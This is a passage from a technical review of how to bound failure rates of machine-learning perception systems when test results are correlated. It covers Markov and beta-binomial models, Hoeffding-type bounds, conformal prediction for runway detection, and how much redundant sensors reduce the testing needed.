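- With a stated probability, successive results are negatively correlated, so that failures tend to alternate with successes.
- With probability d, successive results are positively correlated, so that failures cluster.

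For a test of n trials without failure, the lowest confidence that p is below b is approximately

g e⁻ⁿᵋ / [g e⁻ⁿᵋ + (1 − g − d) e⁻ⁿᵇ + d].

The three terms in the denominator describe three kinds of system that could have passed. One just meets the goal, one just misses the bound and has independent failures, and one just misses the bound and has perfectly correlated failures. The perfectly correlated system either passes or fails every test, so its chance of passing is 1 − b for any n, or 0.9999 when b = 10⁻⁴. Negative correlation has no noticeable effect, because a long clean record is evidence against it.

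The table gives the formula's values for a baseline case in Salako and Zhao, with g = 75%, ε = 10⁻⁵ and b = 10⁻⁴. The 1% doubt about independence is an added assumption.

| Clean tests | Independence certain | d = 1% | d = 1%, system may be fault-free (ε = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88% | 87% | 88% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| 100,000 | above 99.9% | 96.5% | 98.7% |
| 500,000 | above 99.9% | 34% | 98.7% |
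| 1,000,000 | above 99.9% | 0.3% | 98.7% |

With a 1% doubt, confidence peaks after about 54,000 clean tests and then falls towards zero. Even a system that meets the goal of 10⁻⁵ would probably fail at least once in 500,000 tests, whereas one with perfectly correlated results probably would not. A very long clean record therefore begins to suggest that the tests are correlated. Salako and Zhao found the same rise and fall with three complete priors for p, all with a mean of 10⁻⁴, when they assigned 5% probability to each kind of correlation. They prove that confidence eventually falls to zero in this setting if the assessor allows any chance of positive correlation.

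For 100,000 clean tests with ε = 10⁻⁵, Salako and Zhao report a 99% bound of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ if independence is certain. If the assessor gives positive correlation a probability of only 0.35%, the bound rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher. The bound jumps because the perfectly correlated system alone then accounts for more than 1% of the remaining probability, and more clean tests cannot reduce that share.

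Assuming independence makes little difference early in testing, when doubt about independence is very small, or when the system may contain no faults. In the last case, confidence levels off instead of collapsing because a fault-free system would also pass every test. The 99% bound after 100,000 tests is then 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ under independence and rises with doubt about that assumption. This last exception may apply to a simple reactor protection system, but Salako and Zhao don't expect it to apply to automated driving, which relies on imperfect machine learning.

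A few failures can support higher confidence that a system meets its failure-rate goal than no failures would. A perfectly correlated system would have failed either every test or no test, so mixed results rule out perfect correlation. Confidence can then approach certainty as tests without failures accumulate, although each earlier failure considerably increases the testing needed. Salako and Zhao illustrate this with vehicles that must have fewer than 10⁻⁸ fatal events per mile, counting each mile as one trial. But if the failures are isolated and the assessor's belief in positive correlation is at least as strong as the belief that the system meets the goal, confidence is zero however long testing continues.

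Salako and Zhao argue that an assessor cannot dismiss the worst case, a camera that fails either always or never, without further evidence, even though critics could object that nobody believes in such a camera. They add that it has realistic counterparts. The test cases may all be too easy, or the scoring program may miss failures. In both situations, a million clean tests could be no more informative than a thousand. The remedy is to check the scoring and the choice of tests.

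Another reply, for perception, is that the four statements put no upper limit on L, and a defensible limit would prevent much of the collapse. If L cannot exceed L_max trials, the last term in the formula becomes d exp(−nb/L_max). In the example with d = 1%, a limit of five trials raises the confidence after 100,000 clean tests from 96.5% to 99.5%, and confidence keeps rising with further clean tests. With a limit of 100 trials, confidence still falls in the long run. The limit has to be below b/ε, which is 10 here, so that a system that misses the bound starts bursts more often than one that meets the goal.

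The choice of trial matters even more. Consecutive frames are certainly correlated, so if each frame is a trial, d is practically 1, and clean frames add almost no confidence under the method without a limit on L. If the system may be fault-free, confidence stays at about g, or 75% in the example, however long the test. Whole drives or approaches are better trials because they could plausibly be independent, which may justify a small d.

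Another objection is that the worst-case priors are unrealistic because they put all their weight on a few exact failure rates. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, answer that the partial statements, not these priors, describe what the assessor believes. The priors are the most cautious reading of the evidence. Salako and Muhammad also stress that conservatism depends on the claim, since the worst prior for one claim need not be the worst for another.

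Their result for future operation illustrates this. Suppose an assessor with the same g and ε has seen 100,000 clean tests, assumes independence, and wants the probability of another 100,000 without failure. The prior that is worst for the bound of 10⁻⁴ puts the other 25% of its weight just above that bound and gives a probability of 37%. The worst prior for future operation puts that weight at 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ and gives 34%. A failure rate slightly above the goal lowers the probability more than a much higher one, which would already have caused failures in the test. So an assessor who changes the claim has to redo the calculation.

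The chain's assumptions also limit where these results apply. Salako and Zhao acknowledge that the chain treats all failures alike, makes each result depend directly only on the previous one, and keeps the kind of correlation the same throughout operation. It cannot represent weather that returns with the seasons or a runway that is always difficult.

### Failure rates that differ between groups

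The beta-binomial model describes tests in which each group has its own failure rate. Suppose the groups are runways, and each approach either succeeds or fails as a whole, so burst lengths don't matter. Each runway's failure rate is drawn from a beta distribution, which lies between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, A and B. Given the runways' rates, the approaches are independent of one another. The average failure rate is p = A/(A + B), and the correlation between outcomes of approaches to the same runway is r = 1/(A + B + 1).

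The variation in the rate matters because all approaches to a runway share one rate. If the rate were drawn afresh for every approach, the approaches would be independent trials with failure rate p. After i clean approaches at a runway, a low rate there is more likely, and the chance that the next approach is also clean is (B + i)/(A + B + i). Multiplying these chances for i = 0 to m − 1 gives the probability of m clean approaches at one runway. Raising the product to the power K gives the probability for K runways, and the bound is the p at which this probability equals 5%.

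The next table gives the 95% upper bound on the average failure rate when no test fails, assuming r = 0.05. The last column multiplies the rule-of-three bound by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r.

| Test without failure | Independent approaches | Beta-binomial | Rule of three with design effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 runways, 50 approaches at each | 0.30% | 0.60% | 1.03% |
| 20 runways, 500 approaches at each | 0.03% | 0.24% | 0.78% |
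| 200 runways, 50 approaches at each | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.10% |

Testing ten times as many approaches at the same runways lowers the beta-binomial bound by a factor of 2.5, while testing ten times as many runways lowers it by a factor of ten. The design effect gives higher bounds because, like n/τ, it matches the variance rather than the probability of a test with no failures.

The beta distribution is a convenient assumption that a clean test cannot confirm. Across all distributions of rates with r = 0.05, the bound in the first row ranges from 0.31% to 0.85%. The bound is highest when the failure rate is near 6% on about 15% of the runways and zero on the rest. A split like this is also the most plausible exception to a smooth distribution, since a few runways may have unusual markings. The design effect's bound of 1.03% covers even this case.

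A more serious objection is that the calculation needs a value for r, and a test without failures cannot be used to estimate r or L. Near misses and earlier versions can be used to estimate r, with the same weaknesses. An analyst who cannot justify any value can treat each runway as a single trial. Twenty runways without failures then support only the claim that the average failure rate is below 14%.

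## Guarantees under weaker assumptions about dependence

The bounds so far rely on a model of the errors, such as a two-state Markov chain, or on approximations that need long recordings. Other results hold for any number of frames and any shape of error distribution, but they give much wider bounds. They build on an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. If n errors are independent and lie between 0 and 1, the probability that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this to 5% gives

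ε = √(ln 20/(2n)) ≈ 1.22/√n.

For 10,000 independent frames, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate that is 1.2 percentage points above the measured rate. If the system makes errors on 100 of those frames, the normal approximation adds only 0.16 points, because it uses the small variance of rare errors. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance, that of a fair coin. Extending it to correlated frames requires a measure of how quickly the dependence between frames fades as they get further apart.

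### Mixing and Yu's blocks

A series is mixing if the distant past gradually stops affecting the future. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008), in *Stability Bounds for Stationary φ-mixing and β-mixing Processes*, measure this with a coefficient β(k), which is unrelated to the β of the two-state chain. Knowing the series up to now can change the probabilities of events at least k frames ahead. Each possible past has a largest such change, and β(k) is the average of these largest changes over all pasts. The series is β-mixing if β(k) falls to zero as k grows. The stricter φ-mixing uses the maximum over all pasts instead of the average.

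For a two-state chain with error rate p and correlation φ between neighbouring frames, β(k) = 2p(1 − p)φᵏ. After a wrong frame, the chance of an error k frames later is (1 − p)φᵏ above the long-run rate, and after a correct frame it is pφᵏ below. β(k) is the average of these two differences, weighted by the proportions of wrong and correct frames, p and 1 − p.

The statistician Bin Yu published the standard way to use β(k) in 1994, and Mohri and Rostamizadeh trace the idea to Bernstein in 1927. It has four steps:

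1. Cut the n frames into 2μ blocks of a frames each.
2. Keep every second block, which leaves a gap of a frames between kept blocks.
3. Replace the kept blocks with imaginary ones that are independent of one another but have the same distribution inside, including any bursts. This changes the probability of any event by at most (μ − 1)β(a).
4. Apply Hoeffding's inequality to the μ block error rates, and add (μ − 1)β(a) to the probability that the bound fails.

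The number of kept blocks then takes the place of the sample size, as *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains.

The earlier hour of 30 Hz video, with a correlation time constant of one second, has 108,000 frames, equivalent to 1,800 effective samples. Blocks of 300 frames, or ten seconds, leave μ = 180 kept blocks. If β(k) is at most exp(−k/30), which decays at the same rate as the correlation, the penalty is at most 179 × e⁻¹⁰, or 0.8%. That leaves 4.2% of the permitted 5% for Hoeffding's inequality, which gives an ε of 9.4 percentage points. If 1% of the kept frames are wrong, the upper bound on the error rate is 10.4%, compared with 1.4% from the normal approximation with 1,800 effective samples.

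Shorter blocks would not help. Blocks of 250 frames would leave 216 of them, but the penalty alone would be 5.2%, which exceeds the 5% failure probability that a 95% bound allows. Using the discarded half doesn't help either, because those blocks require a second bound and a second penalty, and ε grows to 10.6 points.

The count drops from 1,800 to 180 because the effective sample size n/τ only has to reproduce the variance of the mean, while blocking requires gaps long enough to make all the blocks nearly jointly independent. Here that takes ten time constants. Hoeffding's inequality also gives a block of 300 frames no more weight than a single frame, even though averaging within the block reduces its variance.

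### A Hoeffding inequality for Markov chains

A tighter bound is available if the errors depend on an underlying state that follows a Markov chain. The state might consist of the weather, the light and the vehicle's position. The errors themselves need not form a Markov chain, only the state does. For errors between 0 and 1, the inequality is

P(true rate − measured rate ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²(1 − λ)/(1 + λ)).

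Here λ is the largest correlation between any quantity computed from the current state and any quantity computed from the next one, and 1 − λ is the spectral gap. *Hoeffding's inequalities for geometrically ergodic Markov chains on general state space* (Miasojedow, 2012) proved a bound of this type without assuming that the chain is reversible. *Hoeffding's lemma for Markov Chains and its applications to statistical learning* (2018) extended it to quantities whose definition changes over time, such as an error limit that tightens as an aircraft descends.

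The factor (1 − λ)/(1 + λ) equals 1/τ for a first-order autoregressive series with φ = λ, and for a two-state chain. In these cases the inequality is Hoeffding's with n/τ in place of n. For the hour of video, it gives an ε of 2.9 points, compared with 9.4 from blocking. Kachaiev (2026), in *A short operator proof of Hoeffding inequalities for Markov chains*, gives a shorter proof and explains why no larger factor can be correct for all chains. A two-state chain that is wrong half the time reaches the limit for small deviations.

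The factor can still overstate the dependence between a particular system's errors, because λ describes the most persistent part of the state, however little that part affects the errors. In the earlier example with ten-second spells of rain, the errors have a τ of 291, but the rain has (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) ≈ 587. The guarantee therefore gives the hour an effective sample size of 184 instead of 370. If the state includes dirt that stays on the lens for days, λ is so close to 1 that an hour of driving gives no useful bound.

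The inequality also assumes that the recording starts in a typical state, but Kachaiev gives a correction for other starts. If every test begins in conditions that make up a tenth of operating time, the bound is up to ten times more likely to fail, and ε for the hour must rise from 2.9 to 3.8 points to keep the same confidence.

### Why certification needs more than these bounds

Hoeffding's inequality is loosest when failures are rare. Showing that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁷ after a test without failures requires 1.5 × 10¹⁴ effective samples with Hoeffding's inequality, but 3 × 10⁷ independent trials with the rule of three. Bernstein-type inequalities use the actual variance and are much tighter for rare failures. Kachaiev cites a version for Markov chains by Paulin (2015), but it still requires a bound on how long the dependence lasts.

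That bound has to come from outside the theorem. Mohri and Rostamizadeh note that mixing can be checked and its rate estimated in some cases, such as Gaussian or Markov processes. For camera errors, this would require the kind of model that the method was supposed to avoid. A wrong rate can void the result. If the time constant in the example is two seconds instead of one, the penalty for blocks of 300 frames exceeds 100%, so the calculated bound guarantees nothing.

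A series can have short-lived autocorrelation and still not be mixing. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, use a series in which each value is half the sum of the previous value and a coin toss worth 0 or 1. The correlation halves with every step, so τ is only 3. But the binary digits of each value record all the earlier tosses, so the present value determines the entire past and β(k) never falls. The mean of this series is still easy to estimate. Zhai and colleagues replace mixing with a measure of how much changing one random input alters the series k steps later. For this series, that measure shrinks quickly as k grows.

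### Comparing networks at equal effective sample size

Gahtan and Bronstein (2025), in *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks*, used blocking to study how well networks learn from correlated data. Their temporal convolutional networks predict the next value of a series from the previous 32. They focused on the generalization gap, which is the test error minus the training error.

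Their proof keeps one example from each block instead of keeping every second block. With 18,000 values and a correlation of 0.8 between neighbours, the usual formula gives 2,000 effective samples, but only about 230 examples are far enough apart for the proof. The resulting bounds were orders of magnitude above the measured gaps. They are loose partly because they hold for all networks of a given type at once, since training could select any of them. Certification doesn't need this, because a certification test evaluates one frozen network on separate data.

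The experiments compared four strengths of correlation on artificial first-order autoregressive series. A series of 4,096 values has about 2,731 effective samples if the correlation is 0.2 and 455 if it is 0.8. Gahtan and Bronstein therefore matched the series by effective sample size instead of length. Reaching 2,000 effective samples took 3,000 values at a correlation of 0.2 and 18,000 at 0.8. The average gap was then 0.074 for the weakly correlated series and 0.018, or 76% smaller, for the strongly correlated one. They suggest that the networks can exploit regularities in correlated data.

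The evidence for this reduction is weaker than they report. They give p < 0.001, but their means and standard deviations give p ≈ 0.045 with 12 runs in each group. The 12 runs also combine networks of four different depths.

A more basic problem is that the experiment used an effective sample size calculated from the series, not from the networks' errors. In an autoregressive series, a well-trained network can predict everything except the independent noise added at each step. Its errors are then nearly independent at any correlation, so the strongly correlated series, which has six times as many values, provides six times as much evidence about them. The measured gaps were roughly inversely proportional to the amount of data, so the extra values alone would reduce the gap by about 83%. The result probably reflects the choice of series for calculating τ more than a benefit of correlation.

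### Conformal prediction for runway detection

Conformal prediction leaves the network unchanged and surrounds each output with a region that contains the true value with a chosen probability, called the coverage. The developer needs n calibration frames with known true values and a score for how wrong each output is, such as the position error in metres. For a coverage of 1 − α, the cutoff is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. The region for a new frame contains every value whose score would be at most the cutoff. With 999 calibration frames and 90% coverage, the cutoff is the 900th smallest score.

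The guarantee requires the calibration frames and the new frame to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. The new frame's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, so it is at or below the cutoff with probability at least 1 − α. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but consecutive video frames are not.

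In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) apply the method to the first stage of a landing system, which draws a box around the runway. Later stages receive only the contents of the box, so cutting off a corner of the runway can make the position estimate inaccurate. They calculate a separate margin for each side of the box and allow each side a quarter of the permitted error. On images from LARD, a public set of mostly synthetic runway images, they aimed for 70% coverage and measured 73.9% to 77.1% across two detectors and two kinds of margin. The boxes grew by 7 to 12 pixels per side on average. A detection score that counts only boxes containing the entire runway rose from about 1 to between 53 and 57 out of 100.

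A 70% target is suitable for a demonstration but far from a safety requirement. With four separate margins, a finite cutoff requires at least 4/α − 1 calibration boxes, or about 40,000 for 99.99% coverage. Zouzou and colleagues also point out that the guarantee depends on calibration conditions matching test conditions. The method can also serve as a safeguard during flight. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) lists it among the monitors that discard outputs that are too uncertain.

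### Calibration frames from a few recordings

The stated coverage is an average over possible calibration sets, so the actual coverage with any one set may be higher or lower. In the simulations in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025), this variation was acceptably small with 1,000 independent calibration points, but with fewer points it became so large that the guarantee was a poor guide to actual coverage.

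Ten thousand frames from a few approaches can behave like only a few independent frames. Suppose they come from 20 approaches of 500 frames each, and all frames in an approach have the same score. For 99% coverage, the cutoff has rank 9,901, which is the highest of the 20 approach scores. A new approach exceeds it with probability 1/21, so the average coverage is only 95.2%, and the system misses almost five times as often as intended. With a 90% target, the average coverage is 90.5%, but there is a 7% chance that the actual coverage for new approaches is below 80%.

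*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) provides a coverage guarantee for repeated measurements within independent groups. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) states that this method requires the groups to be exchangeable with one another, and the observations within each group to be exchangeable too. Frames from the same approach fail the second condition because their errors change with distance. The developer can avoid this condition by scoring each approach by its worst frame. Prediction regions set by the highest score among 99 exchangeable approaches will contain the true value in every frame of a new approach with probability at least 99%. Fewer than 99 approaches are not enough for this guarantee, however many frames they contain.

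### Why the loss of coverage is often small

Within one long recording, conformal prediction often works well even though neighbouring frames are far from exchangeable. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, prove that for a stationary series the coverage of the next frame falls short of the target by at most

g/(n + 1) + 2β(g),

for whichever gap g makes this smallest. In the hour of video, a gap of 300 frames gives a loss of at most 0.3 percentage points. Earlier results, which relied on blocking, had √(g/n) in place of the first term, or about 5 points here.

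The proof deletes a stretch of g frames from the series and swaps the two remaining pieces. If the deleted stretch is long enough, the pieces are nearly independent, and swapping them hardly changes their joint distribution. The last frame is then nearly interchangeable with frames elsewhere in the recording, as the rank argument requires. Removing g of the n scores shifts the rank of the cutoff by at most g, so the deletion has little effect on coverage. If the network also uses the previous L frames, the loss of coverage grows by about L/n. Barber and Pananjady also construct series for which the loss is at least (1 − α)/4 of the bound, so nobody can improve the bound by more than a constant factor without further assumptions.

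This loss is in percentage points, so its importance depends on the target coverage. A loss of 0.3 points is negligible for 90% coverage, but for 99.9% coverage it could quadruple the permitted rate of misses.

The result also concerns average coverage, and correlation does most of its damage to the spread around the average. Zhai and colleagues study the share of frames covered in one particular test, which follows directly after calibration. With n calibration frames, m test frames and short-lived dependence, the standard deviation of this share is approximately

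√(α(1 − α)τ(1/n + 1/m)),

where τ belongs to the 0/1 series that marks whether each frame is covered. If calibration and testing each take an hour of the video, the target is 90% and τ is 60, this is 1.0 percentage point, compared with 0.13 for independent frames. A measured coverage of 88.5% would then be no cause for alarm.

In their simulations of two models from finance, the standard deviation was 1.40 and 1.97 times the value for exchangeable data. A test that assumed exchangeability and was designed to have a 5% false alarm rate had rates of 16% and 32%. They estimate the correct standard deviation from the variation between blocks of calibration data, much as in the batch-means method.

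Coverage varies more when dependence fades very slowly. In the most persistent model, with more than a million values each for calibration and testing, the measured coverage for a 90% target ranged from 84.3% to 94.0% in the middle 95% of simulations. The spread in this model shrinks only with the fifth root of the sample size, so halving the spread takes 32 times as much data.

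## Planning the amount of testing, and what redundant sensors can save

The number of independent trials a test plan needs depends on the target failure rate. For a modest target, a few hundred may be enough. The targets common in automated driving require so many trials that developers often look for ways to avoid running them all, such as installing several sensors and testing each one against a weaker target.

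### From a target to a number of trials

Thomas and Conrad report that safe.trAIn, a German research project on driverless trains, considers a 1% probability of failure on demand an appropriate objective. A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act, such as when there is an obstacle on the track. If the true probability of failure is 1%, the chance that n independent demands all succeed is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. So 299 independent demands without a failure support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the probability is at most 1%. For comparison, they also cite research in which train drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility.

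A system that only just meets the objective will almost certainly fail this test, so the developer also has to plan for a reasonable chance of passing. A longer test that allows a few failures improves that chance.

| Failures allowed | Demands needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |

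The tester must choose a row before the test begins. If a tester plans for 299 demands but extends the test to 473 after seeing one failure, a system with a failure rate of exactly 1% has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. Berk and colleagues give the same warning about their Bayesian test plans, although a Bayesian posterior doesn't depend on the stopping rule.

Berk and colleagues' own target is far harder to meet. They need 1.92 × 10⁷ hours without an error to conclude with 95% probability that a sensor makes fewer than 10⁻⁷ safety-relevant errors per hour. That is about 2,200 years of continuous driving for one car, or more than two years for a thousand cars. If the network is retrained during those two years, somebody has to justify counting the hours driven before the retraining.

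The rule of three would require 3.0 × 10⁷ hours. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice when no earlier information is available, accounts for the difference because it gives extra weight to low error rates. Berk and colleagues call this choice conservative, but it reduces the required testing by 36%. They note that a flat prior reproduces the classical figure, and an applicant whose safety case depends on that reduction should probably use the flat prior. Even with the Jeffreys prior, a single error during the test doubles the requirement to about 3.9 × 10⁷ hours.

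Their weather plan assigns 5% of the hours, or 960,000, to snow. If no errors occur in those hours, they show only that the error rate in snow is below 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is twenty times the target. The plan supports a claim about the year-round average, but showing that the system meets the target in snow would take as many hours in snow as the whole plan contains.

### The frames needed to show better-than-human driving

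In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) estimate how many labelled frames it would take to show directly that a car's perception is safer than a human driver. They start from Germany's 2019 rate of 4.0 traffic deaths per billion kilometres and work through the following steps.

| Step | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Distance per fatal accident with human drivers | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km |
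| Frames, at one per 10 m or one per metre | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ | 2.5 × 10¹² |
| Times 3.0 or 9.2, for 95% or 99.99% confidence | 7.5 × 10¹⁰ | 2.3 × 10¹³ |
| Times 10 or 100, because people expect machines to be safer | 7.5 × 10¹¹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Times 2 or 10, because perception is only one cause of accidents | 1.5 × 10¹² | 2.3 × 10¹⁶ |

In the best case, labelling at 5 minutes per frame and the German minimum wage would cost €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's gross domestic product that year. The last two steps are ad hoc, as Gottschalk and colleagues say, and account for a factor of 20 to 1,000. Counting injuries instead of deaths would reduce the data needed about a hundredfold, which still leaves 15 billion frames.

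The second row contains their discount for correlated frames. They argue that frames less than a metre apart are probably highly correlated, but that after 10 metres the earlier frame is little evidence of whether the car is safe now. This discount reduces the number of frames by a factor of only two to seven compared with labelling every frame of a 20 to 30 Hz camera. The 10-metre distance is a guess and probably too short, because a car at 50 km/h covers it in 0.7 seconds, while a low sun can blind a camera for several seconds.

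The discount reduces only the amount of labelling, and a longer correlation would not shorten the test. The claim concerns accidents per kilometre, so the best case requires 15 billion kilometres of driving regardless of how many frames the developer labels.

### Spending a labelling budget

Thinning, which means labelling only some of the frames in a recording, saves work but adds no information. How much evidence it loses depends on how long failures last. In the earlier example of a million clean frames, with bursts that average ten frames and vary in length as in a two-state Markov chain, labelling every frame gives a 95% upper bound of 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ on the share of wrong frames. If the developer labels one frame in ten, a burst has a 65% chance of including a labelled frame, and the bound rises to 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. With one frame in a hundred, the chance is 10% and the bound is 3.0 × 10⁻⁴. Going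 from every frame to one in ten saves 900,000 labels and raises the bound by about 50%, while going from one in ten to one in a hundred saves only another 90,000 and makes the bound more than six times higher.

Gottschalk and colleagues reject skipping frames that contain no other road users to reduce testing, because fatal accidents with driver-assistance systems have begun in situations that people would have considered harmless. Leaving out "harmless" frames without evidence that somebody can tell them from dangerous ones assumes part of what the test is supposed to show.

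The developer must also decide how to divide the budget between new recordings and more labels per recording. Let a recording cost c_r, a labelled frame c_f, and let r be the within-group correlation, with each recording as a group. With G recordings of m labelled frames each, the variance of the error rate is

(σ²/G)[r + (1 − r)/m],

which is the design effect formula rearranged, and the cost is G(c_r + mc_f). For a fixed budget, the lowest variance is where the product of variance and cost is smallest. This product contains one term that grows with m, namely rc_fm, and one that shrinks, (1 − r)c_r/m. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so

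m = √[(c_r/c_f)(1 − r)/r].

If a recording costs 400 times as much as a labelled frame and r = 0.05, the best number is √(400 × 19) ≈ 87 frames per recording. The table shows the effective number of samples for a budget equal to the cost of 100,000 labels, which must also cover the recordings. The last column assumes 90-second landing approaches with evenly spaced labels, and an error autocorrelation time of three seconds within each approach, similar to the values measured for Daedalean's landing system.

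| Labelled frames per recording | Recordings | Effective samples, independent deviations | Effective samples, autocorrelation time of 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 249 | 249 | 249 |
| 20 | 238 | 2,442 | 2,323 |
| 45 | 225 | 3,160 | 2,606 |
| 87 | 205 | 3,371 | 2,477 |
| 500 | 111 | 2,141 | 1,360 |

Autocorrelation lowers the best number of frames to label from 87 to about 45, or one every two seconds. The optimum is quite flat, so a rough guess at r loses few effective samples. Labelling 87 frames instead of 45 loses only 5% of them, while labelling 500 loses almost half.

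If the developer already owns thousands of recordings, c_r is close to zero, and under the formula it is best to label one frame from each of as many recordings as possible. But single frames can't show how long errors last, so the developer should still label some recordings completely to measure τ and the burst length. The formula minimises the variance of an average, but a claim about the rate of short failures also needs labels close enough together to catch them.

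### The arithmetic of independent channels

Suppose a car has two channels, each a sensor with its own network, and overlooks a pedestrian only if both channels do. If each channel fails in one encounter in a thousand and the failures are independent, both fail in one encounter in a million. Testing the complete system against a target of 10⁻⁶ takes 3 million encounters without a failure, while testing each channel against 10⁻³ takes about 3,700. The channel figure is higher than the 3,000 given by the rule of three because the 5% chance of a wrong conclusion is split between two claims.

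For better-than-human driving, Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that two independent channels would reduce the best case from 1.5 trillion frames to 52 million, and the distance from 15 billion kilometres to about 520,000. For three channels they give 1.54 million frames, but this figure leaves out the correction for testing several claims at once. With the correction, their formula gives 2.1 million. A large company could collect either number of frames.

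If the channels' failures have correlation ρ and each channel fails with probability p, the probability that both fail is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

For rare failures, ρ is nearly the probability that one channel fails when the other has failed. Most statisticians would call a correlation of 0.01 negligible, but with p = 10⁻³ it makes the system fail in 11 encounters in a million, instead of the one expected if the channels failed independently. The independence calculation is roughly right only if ρ is well below p. Gottschalk and colleagues find that a correlation of 0.01 leaves at least 15 billion frames to test in the best case, or 37 billion with separate test sets and the correction for several claims.

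Letting either channel raise the alarm also increases false alarms, because the system produces those of both channels. A majority vote among three or more channels is a compromise between missed detections and false alarms.

### A majority vote among three sensors

Berk and colleagues study three identical sensors whose combined output is wrong when at least two of them are wrong in the same measurement cycle. The target for the system is again 10⁻⁷ errors per hour. If the sensors are independent, each is allowed one error every 20 hours, and 40 error-free hours of testing are enough to show this. If the sensors always fail together, each needs the full 1.92 × 10⁷ hours of testing.

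To cover the cases in between, they use the beta-binomial model, which above described runways with different failure rates, and a second model for very small correlations. For rare errors, the beta-binomial model gives a system error rate equal to the single-sensor rate multiplied by

ρ[3 − 4ρ/(1 + ρ)].

The testing needed for each sensor shrinks by the same factor. In the table, the hours for correlations of 0, 0.0001 and 1 come from Berk and colleagues, and the others come from the formula.

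| Correlation between sensors | System errors as a share of one sensor's errors | Clean hours needed for each sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | negligible | 40 |
| 0.0001 | 0.03% | 5,900 |
| 0.01 | 3% | 570,000 |
| 0.1 | 26% | 5.1 million |
| 0.25 | 55% | 10.6 million |
| 0.6 | 90% | 17.3 million |
| 1 | 100% | 19.2 million |

A correlation of 0.01 raises the required testing from 40 hours to 570,000, and at 0.1 each sensor needs about a quarter of the hours that a lone sensor would need. Berk and colleagues warn that if each sensor has an error rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, even a correlation of 10⁻⁵ makes the system's error rate seven million times higher than it would be if the sensors were independent.

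They regard their results as conservative, because modern methods for fusing sensor data should do better than a simple vote. But the 40 hours also depend on the optimistic assumption that each error lasts one cycle of 0.05 seconds, so two independent errors coincide only if they fall in the same cycle. If each error lasts two seconds, or 40 cycles, errors can begin up to 39 cycles apart and still overlap. Three sensors that each err once in 20 hours would then produce overlapping errors about 80 times as often as the target allows, even though the sensors are independent of one another. Each sensor would need about 350 clean hours instead of 40. Errors that persist therefore also reduce the benefit of redundancy, and a plan for redundant sensors needs the burst length of each one.

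### Do separately trained networks fail independently?

Gottschalk and colleagues tested this on small image-recognition networks. They trained pairs of networks on two public datasets, EMNIST (handwritten letters) and CIFAR10 (small photos of animals and vehicles). Within a pair, the training images, the architecture, and the method for setting the initial weights could each be the same or different. They ran each combination ten times.

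When the networks were trained on the same images, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 on letters and 0.73 to 0.74 on photos. Changing the architecture or the initial weights made almost no difference. Training on different images lowered the correlation to about 0.58 on letters and 0.65 on photos, which is still far too high for redundancy to save much testing.

Even this reduction in correlation brought no safety benefit, because the networks with separate training images were also less accurate. Average accuracy fell from 91.2% to 89.6% on letters and from 72% to 66% on photos. With these numbers, the formula for joint failures gives a rate of 6.5% on letters whether the training images are shared or separate. On photos, the rate rises from about 22% with shared images to 26% with separate ones. Reporting only the correlation would therefore make separate training images look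 like an improvement.

They also tested whether the networks were independent among images of similar difficulty, by sorting the images into eight groups according to how uncertain the networks were. The correlation was between 0.23 and 0.45 among the images the networks were most uncertain about, and close to 1 among those on which both were most confident. Wrong labels could explain part of this, because two networks that correctly read a mislabelled letter both count as wrong. But a safety monitor based on the networks' own confidence would miss confident errors that both networks share.

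Training can directly reduce the correlation between two networks' errors. Gottschalk and colleagues added a penalty when one network gave weight to the other's wrong answer. A strong penalty brought the correlation on letters below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty gave a correlation near 0.5 and improved the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point.

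Committees of five networks performed far worse than they would have if their errors were independent. On letters, all five ordinary networks were wrong on about 4% of the images, compared with a few in a million for independent networks of the same accuracy. A majority was right on 92% of the images, which is hardly better than a single network and well below the 99%-plus expected under independence. In another experiment, each of five networks was given a view of a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, to stand in for different sensors. The average correlation fell to about 0.25, but all five were still wrong on 3% of the digits, compared with 0.1% expected under independence.

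These preliminary results show that different training data and different viewpoints are not enough to justify assuming independence. They come from tiny images and networks with error rates of 8% to 34%, and they don't give the correlation between a real car's camera and lidar, which measure different physical quantities.

The same correlation limits a cheap way of labelling test data. Gottschalk and colleagues suggest that a strong network could label most of the data, with humans labelling a smaller part as a check. If the labelling network shares most of its errors with the network under test, comparing their outputs will miss those errors, and only the human labels can show how many there are.

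### A railway design with six channels

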